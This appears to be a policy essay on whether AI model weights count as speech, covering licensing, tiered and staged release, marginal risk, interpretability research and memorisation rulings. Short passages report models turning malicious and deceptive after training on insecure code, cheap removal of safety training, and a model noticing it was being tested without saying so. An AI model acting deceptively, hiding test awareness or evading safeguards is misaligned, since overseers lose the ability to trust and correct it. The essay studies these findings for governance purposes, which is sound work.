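When a recording company makes a CD, it starts with a message *m*, such as a song. An encoder turns the song into a file, *E*(*m*), and a decoder, *D*, turns the file back into the song:

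*D*(*E*(*m*)) = *m*

With some formats the match is only approximate, because the encoder discards details that most listeners won't notice. But there is always an original, and a decoder is good if its output is close to it.

Now take a language model with weights *w*. The user adds a prompt, *x*, and the inference software calculates how likely each possible continuation is. It then usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random, which gives an answer, *y*:

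*y* is drawn from *P*(*y* | *x*, *w*)

There is normally no original answer to compare *y* with. The user may have thought of the prompt months after the developer posted the weights, and the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. Paradis mentions temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, but treats it as part of the algorithm, not the model. That is fair, but even with the randomness turned off, the answer depends on a prompt the developer has never seen.

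Suppose someone asks a model for a limerick about why their dog Biscuit hates the postman. Nobody at the company that trained it wrote the limerick or has heard of Biscuit, and the poem is unlikely to be in the training data. The model has produced a message instead of decoding one.

This isn't true of everything a model does. Models can repeat some passages from their training data nearly word for word, and running them then amounts to decoding. Paradis also compares a model to a digital image, which represents the world from a point of view. The weights do contain something like such a representation before anyone types a prompt, as his example of a model trained on Fox News transcripts shows. But people look at an image to see what it represents, while most people who run a model want answers to their own questions.

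An answer can also be new and still be someone's expression. Every player of a video game sees scenes that its designers never saw, but the designers planned the characters, the story and the rules. Paradis imagines an AI system that generates an endless episode of *Seinfeld*, and thinks its algorithms could easily qualify as expression. A developer who trained a model to write in one comic style could make a similar claim. That claim is much harder to make for a general-purpose model, which is useful because its developer did not plan the answers.

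So the comparison with decoding fails for most uses of a general-purpose model, but it does show that supporters of regulation should base their case on what weights do, not on whether people can read them. An argument that depends on weights being unreadable would also weaken whenever researchers got better at interpreting models, even though the models could still do the same damage.

### When release could still count as speech

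Rozenshtein grants two exceptions, one for people who want to use a model and one for people who release it as a protest. He accepts that limits on sharing weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He thinks this seldom happens, because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud and don't need the weights.

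That reply depends on hosted models staying available, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that a government can restrict those too. If officials limited hosted access and open weights at the same time, users would have a much stronger claim. Some users also can't easily switch to a hosted model, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

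The protest exception covers someone who posts weights mainly to send a message, for example that the government should not regulate AI. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny if its reason for the restriction had nothing to do with the message. The Lawfare article illustrates this with a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year. The ban stops protesters from burning effigies, but its purpose is to prevent wildfires.

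### A licence to release a model

Lawmakers who accept this view could require a licence before anyone releases a powerful model. In September 2025, Mark and Scher examined such a scheme, based on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. An agency could control when a company trains a model, releases its weights or offers access through an API. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and learn them in university courses. They don't expect it to protect weights, since nobody discusses a model number by number.

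Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, and the finished building may be beautiful, but the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and fire exits. They admit that critics have a good answer, which is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so function and expression are harder to separate in a model than in a building.

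*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) needs to be read with some caution on the case law. It states that the appeals court in *Bernstein* decided that object code is not protected expression, but Judge Fletcher expressly left that question open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team supervised the project, says on its page for the paper that the subject is outside the team's expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point.

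Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models a high level of First Amendment protection, and to include in the scheme the procedural safeguards that the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Including the safeguards seems prudent. They would take some time and limit the agency's discretion somewhat, but without them a court could strike down the whole scheme. They would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

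Safety testers usually ask a model questions and read its answers, so a judge might conclude that the licence depends on the content of those answers and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win if the tests were narrow and addressed a danger such as help with biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less confident that the government would win if the danger was people losing control of an AI system, which some judges might find too speculative.

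Making a model comply with a narrow rule about weapons could also change its output on other subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also have side effects, such as shifting a model's political slant. A developer could therefore argue that the rule had in practice forced it to alter the opinions expressed in the model's output.

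If a judge instead found that the rule targeted what models can do, the rule would face intermediate scrutiny, and governments have often won software cases under that standard. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Arizona refused to throw out charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. Mark and Scher expect licensing to face larger obstacles outside the First Amendment. Congress would have to authorize an agency to require licenses, and the agency's normal procedures might be too slow for such a fast-changing technology.

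### What lawmakers could do, and whether they should

SB 1047 shows how far the view could go. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as a model helping to make biological weapons capable of mass killing. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse, which would probably have been impossible after it posted the weights. The Lawfare article argues that California could enforce such a rule even if a model kept failing the tests and its developer had to shelve it until safety methods improved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court considered it.

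By the same reasoning, a legislature could require tests before release, delay a release or ban models with a defined dangerous ability, but it couldn't use these powers to suppress a paper explaining how a model works. The three scholars also say courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They would expect a safety rule to fail in court if officials rejected developers' certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet.

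This view doesn't imply that lawmakers should restrict open weights. Rozenshtein generally supports open models and thinks the government should encourage them. He, Salib and Bloomfield disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, and agreed only that the debate should be about its merits rather than its constitutionality.

The drawback of this view is that courts would do little to stop a bad rule. An official who disliked a developer's politics could refuse a licence and cite safety, and the developer would have protection only if it could prove the real motive. That is difficult when the evidence about danger is technical, uncertain and partly secret.

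## The view that weights are both and need rules of their own

A third group thinks that what a particular model can do and who can get it matter more than whether weights are speech or machinery. A model that corrects spelling and a model that can break into a power company's computers are both files of weights, and people can study or run either one. This group would let anyone post the first but would want to test the second before deciding whether to allow that.

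Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say the usual debate confuses the question of how capable an AI system may become with the question of who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. The distinction between knowledge and use doesn't help much with the second question, because a textbook is normally either on sale or secret. Governments regularly answer that question for medicines by letting supermarkets sell aspirin, requiring prescriptions for stronger painkillers, and restricting some drugs to hospitals.

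### Tiers tied to tested capability

Özcan and colleagues want a developer's freedom to release a model openly to depend on how safe it can show the model to be. They complain that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another releases a similar one with hardly any testing, and that outsiders can't check either company's reasoning. They want public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute to develop common risk thresholds and test methods.

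Özcan and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the safety case, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A developer might claim that its model gives beginners no useful help with growing viruses, and support this with a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. The proposal is closer to a procedure than a rule, because Özcan and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be.

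Toh and Jain, who work at the SAFE AI Foundation, are more specific. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Intended users | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises | Open for weaker models, gated or hosted for stronger ones |
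| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Hosted or by formal agreement, with logs of who did what | Never public |

An independent body would assess each model's capability, its autonomy, the field it is meant for, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest result decides the tier:

tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, field tier, purpose tier)

Suppose a company offers a chemistry tutor for schools. Its purpose would put it in the first tier, and so would its autonomy, because it only answers questions. But if tests show that it can give serious help with chemical weapons, its capability puts the whole model in the third tier, however modestly the company describes it. Safety evidence then affects how much access the model gets within its tier, and a developer that hasn't supplied the evidence may have to accept the next tier up until it does.

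The autonomy and purpose scales suit hosted models better than downloadable ones. The autonomy scale runs from level 0, a system that only responds to prompts, to level 4, one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Someone who downloads a level 0 model can connect it to tools and let it act for long periods without supervision. Toh and Jain list this among the things people do with open weights. An assessor would therefore have to score the model with common tools attached as well as in the form the developer released. A declared purpose is also a poor guide to how a downloadable model will be used, because anyone who has the file can use it for something else.

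### Releasing a model in stages or to selected people

A developer can also release a model gradually, by starting with a hosted service, watching how people use it, and posting the weights later if nothing alarming happens. The best reason to do this, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), is that a developer can always release the weights later but can never take them back. Startups and researchers go without the model for a while, but a developer who waits too long can correct the mistake.

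OpenAI did something similar in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company promised to test a planned open-weight model under its own safety framework, then delayed the release, citing safety. It released a model that August. Nobody outside the company could have made it wait or checked its tests against a common standard.

Gated release means giving the weights only to approved people. For models that exceed a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download them. They compare this to UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved scientists. But a single leak defeats the arrangement. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

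A sandbox avoids this problem by letting researchers work with a model on someone else's computers without receiving the weights. If the host also let them examine the model's internal calculations, they could do much of the research that people usually say requires open weights. A sandbox would do less for the hospitals and startups that need to run a model on their own machines. Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies for access, as with the bird flu papers.

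Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that models may eventually become too capable to be released openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this might be the safest course. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that a tiered system would then ban open release of the models that matter most, as Toh and Jain's scheme already does.

### Separate rules for separate components

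Nobel and colleagues object to treating an AI system as either open or closed. They divide it into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, the applications built on top, and the people involved. Each can be more or less open, which they call "differential openness". A regulator could, for example, let a company keep its weights private but require it to publish its system prompts and records of serious incidents.

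Their account of an image dataset shows why the components need separate treatment, since opening one can both help and harm safety. Investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset. They could do this because the dataset was open, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the same thing from a model's weights. But that openness had also given the material to people training image generators.

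This approach would preserve much of the split between knowledge and use. Papers and most code could remain unrestricted while the government restricted only the weights of dangerous models. Besides licensing, Nobel and colleagues consider liability, competition, intellectual property and trade law, as well as government funding. Rozenshtein, one of the three, has argued separately that sharing weights generally isn't speech, so someone can view weights as machinery under the Constitution and still want finer distinctions in policy.

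However, regulators can't treat the components as independent. Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing the weights, training data and code together gives attackers more to work with. Although considering the components separately doesn't settle when to restrict the weights, it does help regulators notice when a rule about one component amounts to a ban on another. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed continuing duties that no developer could meet after posting the weights. They say nobody ever proposed anything comparable for open-source software, where restrictions targeted narrow functions such as unlocking DVDs.

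### Licensing that protects speech just in case

All these designs could require an official to approve a release, which in the United States raises the question of prior restraint. In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights are speech. This caution seems justified, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

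The classic list of such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which the court in *Bernstein* also relied on when it ruled against the encryption rules. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It required censors to act within a short, fixed deadline and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to ban a film, and it required a prompt ruling from a judge.

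For weights, this kind of rule might give an agency 60 days to test a model. If the agency objected, it would have to go to court and prove that the model exceeded a published threshold. This would protect a developer whose politics annoyed the agency much better than the machinery view alone would, because the agency couldn't delay the application indefinitely.

It is hard to decide what should happen if the agency misses its deadline. The delay matters more here than in film censorship, where little is lost if a film opens because the censors ran out of time, because a dangerous model may be public for good. Lawmakers could let a judge extend the delay if the agency produced early evidence of a specific danger, but they would have to limit the extensions to keep the deadline meaningful.

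Lawmakers might not need the full procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require it for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say. A licence that depended only on a model's ability to break into computers might be exempt too, but a developer would argue that testers have to read the model's answers. If weights are speech, an agency that acted promptly and fairly could still lose in court if its standard restricted too much speech.

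### The same model judged twice

Many people in this group would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a model is good at breaking into the software small hospitals use. In this invented example, criminals would break into 10 hospitals a year without any such model and 60 if one were freely available.

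| Situation | Break-ins without this release | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January, nothing comparable is public | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| In June, a rival of equal ability is already public | 60 | 62 | 2 |

The two extra break-ins in June come from criminals who find this model easier to run than its rival. A regulator that blocked any release adding more than 10 break-ins would stop the model in January and allow it in June, although the file and its test scores were the same. This is sensible, because a ban in June would prevent only two break-ins and deprive everyone else of the model's good uses. But it makes a developer's right to post a file depend on what its competitors have done. Under the law on secrets, the right to publish has always depended partly on what others have already made public. In 1979, *The Progressive* argued that the facts about the hydrogen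 bomb were already on library shelves.

The calculation depends on which rival models count as comparable. A hosted rival matters much less than an open one, because its provider can refuse requests and close accounts. A rival must also match the specific dangerous ability. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic judged its closed model Claude Opus 4 potentially risky for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. They call the two models functionally similar but admit that the benchmarks don't correspond exactly to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. One model can be better than another at mathematics and programming but worse at virology. The contrast shows that companies were applying very different standards, but it doesn't show that releasing the weights of Opus 4 would have added little risk.

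Nobody can count future break-ins, so regulators would have to rely on trials, expert opinion and reports of misuse. They would also disagree about the "without" figure, which is a guess about what criminals would otherwise have done.

### Anthropic's proposal to test open and closed models alike

In late July 2026, after declining to sign the industry letter supporting open weights, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because the people likely to misuse a model for terrorism or crime are rarely legitimate American businesses.

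The company instead supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assuming it, and says that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

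He disagrees with the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a good reason not to generalise from software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours.

Anthropic makes its money from closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company was heading for a stock-market flotation that might value it at a trillion dollars. The measures it supports against chip sales and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Techdirt accused it of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. But Anthropic rejected the measure that would have protected it most directly, a ban on American companies using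 cheap Chinese models.

The same test would also affect the two kinds of developer differently. If a hosted model turns out to help with cyberattacks, its provider can add filters, check customers' identities and watch for abuse. A developer who wants to post the weights has to remove the ability, make safeguards that survive tampering, or not post them. Tse and colleagues go further and argue that open models need stricter triggers for concern, because the provider can't use those later controls to reduce the risk. They wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has the opposite commercial interest to Anthropic's. The unequal effect may therefore be justified, but it remains even if the test is called neutral.

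American policy was moving in a different direction that summer, as the Trump administration had set up a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review should cover them too. By the reasoning of Tse and colleagues, the government was exempting the releases it was least able to correct.

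### Thresholds, tests and the cost of a licence

The easiest things to measure are poor ways to divide models into tiers. Regulators have used the amount of training computation, because a developer knows it in advance. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation. Toh and Jain would therefore let a high figure move a model into a higher tier, but never treat a low figure as proof of safety.

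Size has the same weakness, because a small model can still do serious harm of a particular kind. In 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the Commerce Department's advice to President Biden on open weights, noted that people were making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models well below the government's threshold of 10 billion weights. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are better than either measure, and Toh and Jain think these tests should determine which models belong in the top tier.

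However, tests can miss dangerous abilities, because they cover one version of a model and the people who download it will produce many others. Toh and Jain report that researchers have removed a model's safety training for under $200, so the original's passing a test is weak evidence that modified copies are safe. A careful tester would try to fine-tune the model for harm before approving its release. Even then, the tester might not anticipate a better method that somebody invents a year later, or a group of agents that can together do what the model could not do alone. Since nobody can withdraw open weights after release, a prudent regulator would have to leave a margin for undiscovered abilities, and there is no obvious way to decide how large it should be.

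Testing also costs money, and a fixed cost is hardest on small developers. If an approval cost $2 million, a company spending hundreds of millions on a model would barely notice, but a university laboratory might give up. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, accepts that Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity are credible but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies. It calls for rules that focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone.

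Exempting weaker models, as Anthropic suggests, would spare most small developers. It would not help a newcomer whose open model was nearly as good as the best closed ones, the kind of competitor that established companies have most reason to fear. Governments could pay for the tests, which would remove the fee but not the delay.

Modified models are also hard to regulate. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them adapted from a few originals. An agency could not review every adaptation, but if it exempted them all, it would miss the versions whose safeguards someone had removed. The most workable rule is probably to test the original thoroughly and require a new test only when someone substantially increases a dangerous ability, although people who do that for criminal purposes won't submit their models for testing.

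### How harmless releases can add up

Marginal risk has a weakness of its own, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Return to the hospitals, where criminals break into 10 a year and the regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10. Five developers release models in turn, each slightly better than the last and each adding exactly 10 break-ins. The regulator correctly approves all five:

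10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 60

Limiting each step doesn't limit the total, so the hospitals end up where a single release in January would have put them, even though the regulator would have blocked that release. Developers would also have a reason to release many small improvements instead of one large one, and each could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk on the day the law took effect. The second model would then count as adding 20 break-ins, and the regulator would block it. But if a developer abroad released an equally dangerous model anyway, the regulator would have to keep blocking domestic models that now added almost no risk. NTIA raised a similar difficulty in 2024, warning that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other countries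 with capable developers imposed similar restrictions.

Toh and Jain's tiers could drift in the same way. They define the top tier partly as systems "at or near the frontier", so a model might drop into the middle tier when better ones appear, even though it could still do as much damage as before. To prevent this, an assessor would have to keep the thresholds for dangerous abilities constant and ignore how the model ranked against newer ones.

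Fixed limits need not be permanent. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience as one factor in how much harm a model is likely to do. If hospitals repaired their software, the same model would cause fewer break-ins, and the regulator could safely raise the limit. That is a better reason to allow a release than someone else's earlier release of a similar model, but the hospitals would have to make the repairs before the models arrive.

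## Whether weights tell people anything

The first two views disagree mainly about whether weights communicate. Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading them. Since then, researchers have worked out what some weights do, others have recovered almost all of a novel from a weights file, and judges in London and Munich have ruled on whether weights contain the works used in training. None of this was done to settle a question about free speech, so it supports each side less than it first appears to.

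### Reading the weights themselves

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Much of it looks at activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes a prompt. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) distinguishes activations, which represent information, from weights, which read, transform and write it. Activations change with every prompt and disappear when the computation ends, while the weights that a developer posts stay the same.

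Weights are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many different calculations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a way to split them into parts that people can understand. A tiny network shows the idea. Suppose two units produce the numbers *a* and *b*, and four weights carry them to two units in the next layer:

first total = 3*a* + *b*

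second total = *a* + 3*b*

None of the four weights means much alone, but the same sums can be regrouped:

first total = 2(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*)

second total = 2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*)

One part now responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to the difference between them. When *a* and *b* are equal, the second part contributes nothing, so an experimenter could delete it without changing the result.

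There are many other ways to regroup four weights, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any given text. They then delete the parts that supposedly don't matter and check that the output stays roughly the same. To make the test hard, they search for the deletions most likely to change the output.

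The researchers tried this on a language model with 67 million weights and found parts with recognisable functions. Two of them together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Others help the model choose between "his" and "her", or close a bracket. They also rewrote by hand the part involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

This is evidence that people can learn from weights, but the model is about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight model. The researchers also had to run the model on a lot of text to see which parts mattered when, rather than finding these parts just by looking at the file. Cao and colleagues have used a related method, which ties each part of the weights to the activations it reads or writes, on a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B.

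Another approach is to have a model describe its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain English how fine-tuning changed it. In two small demonstrations, models reported hidden behaviours and summarised what they had learned. A reliable version would help anyone who downloads a modified model from a stranger.

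### Watching a model run

Researchers have made faster progress with activations. In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the neurons, or calculating units, in an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity on each pass increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what activates each neuron studied. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

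Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains what a given neuron responds to, such as mentions of Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and used its description to simulate its activity. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. The descriptions worked best for strong activity, and some neurons had more than one function.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description carried. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model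 had registered that it was being tested but did not say so in its answer.

Goodfire's researchers are optimistic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Anthropic's team is more cautious. On 3 December 2026 its researcher Jack Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus away from fully explaining how neural networks work, because this had proved difficult. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

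These assessments are compatible, because someone could understand most of a model's neurons separately and still not know how they combine to produce a particular answer. Lindsey also has practical reasons for the shift. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who check only the written reasoning will miss more.

The results rule out the simplest version of the machinery view, that weights mean nothing to anybody. But most of what researchers learn is about the model itself, much as people learn about padlocks by taking one apart. The part that detects "it is" came from training, not from a developer trying to tell anyone about grammar, and researchers had to work hard to find it.

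Interpretability helps a free-speech claim most when a researcher posts a model for others to examine. For example, safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that colleagues can practise detecting the fault. Someone who posted such a model with a paper about it could plausibly meet Judge Krause's requirement that a particular use of code communicate ideas. A company that posts a general-purpose model for a million people to run would have a much harder time meeting that requirement.

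### Whole books in the weights

Training sometimes leaves passages of the original text in the weights, which researchers call memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured it for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training.

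The test takes a passage of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *p* would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%. They repeated the test every ten characters to the end of the book.

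Most models had memorised very little of most books, but some had memorised a lot of certain books. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would complete word for word at least 1%, 10% or 50% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books in training.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
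| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, a difference that an average would have hidden.

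A good language model's ability to guess the next 50 tokens of a predictable novel doesn't explain the result for *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues checked this by running the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a ten-trillionth of one per cent chance of an exact match.

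The test uses pieces of the book as prompts, so it doesn't show that someone without the book could extract the text. The researchers showed separately that this is possible for *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it keep extending its own text, with a short program supplying chapter headings when the model stopped. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

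Paradis's comparison with a CD works here because the model is decoding an existing text. But this is only a small part of what the model does, and apparently nobody at Meta intended to distribute *Harry Potter*. The comparison also likens the weights to a pirated CD, so a developer would not want to cite it as proof that its weights are speech.

AI companies have argued the opposite in copyright cases, saying that weights hold only statistical correlations and no one's expression. Opponents would quote that argument against a company that later claimed its weights were a protected compilation of texts. The company could answer that its claim rests on its own choice of texts, not on having stored them, but it would then give up the most concrete evidence that weights contain speech.

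### Getty and GEMA

In November 2025 two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The picture agency Getty Images sued its developer, Stability AI, but dropped its main complaint about training during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty admitted it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK.

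Getty's remaining claim concerned the finished model file. English law forbids importing or distributing an article that is an "infringing copy" of a work. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so weights could have qualified. But she held that an infringing copy must be or contain a copy, and that Stable Diffusion neither stores nor reproduces Getty's pictures. She wrote that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). It made no difference that the developers had copied the pictures to train the model.

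In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics in two hosted models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court ruled OpenAI had infringed copyright both by keeping the lyrics in the models' weights and by reproducing them in answers. Outsiders can't inspect those weights, so the evidence for what they contained had to come largely from the models' output. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court noted that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues looked for memorisation in much the same way.

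OpenAI relied on an exception in European law that lets people copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception covers copying works to assemble training data, but not training that leaves the lyrics in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The copy left in the model no longer served any analysis.

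The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because they were about different models and works. Cooper and colleagues showed that a model can contain one book and hardly any of another, so Smith could be right about Getty's pictures and the Munich court about GEMA's lyrics. But they also approached the question differently. Smith emphasised what weights are and how training produces them, while the Munich court emphasised what people can get out of them. The Munich approach seems better for memorised text, because if standard software can reliably recover a song from a file, the file contains the song in much the same way as a compressed recording does.

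Some lawyers disagree. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" to cover a side effect of training, and that this undermined the exception for data mining. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds some of the reasoning helpful and some unconvincing.

Both are first-instance rulings. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she said could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software in general. In September 2026 the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed the German dispute as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

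The rulings prove fairly little about the split between knowledge and use. Copyright judges ask whether a file holds a copy of a work, not whether the person who shares it is saying anything. A victory for GEMA on appeal would support the claim that weights store information, but Krause has already rejected the idea that every store of information is speech. A victory would also make open release riskier. Cooper and colleagues point out that if weights are a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could count as distributing the book. They see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones.

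### Which research needs the weights

Even if releasing weights isn't speech, withholding them limits what researchers can learn. Lindsey's colleagues can look inside Claude because Anthropic has the weights, while outsiders mostly study whatever they can download. The research on neurons, the work by Cao and colleagues, and the public demonstration of a tool for reading a model's internal concepts all used Qwen models. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) announced that demonstration in October. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' closed models, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

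How much access researchers need depends on the experiment. Someone testing a model for political bias needs only its answers. Measuring memorisation as Cooper and colleagues did takes the probability of each token, which a provider could report. Studying neurons requires activations, and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues requires running the model repeatedly with parts of its weights removed. A host could support nearly all of this by running the researchers' software next to the model in a sandbox. But it would have to check what left the sandbox, because detailed probabilities and activations could help someone copy the model.

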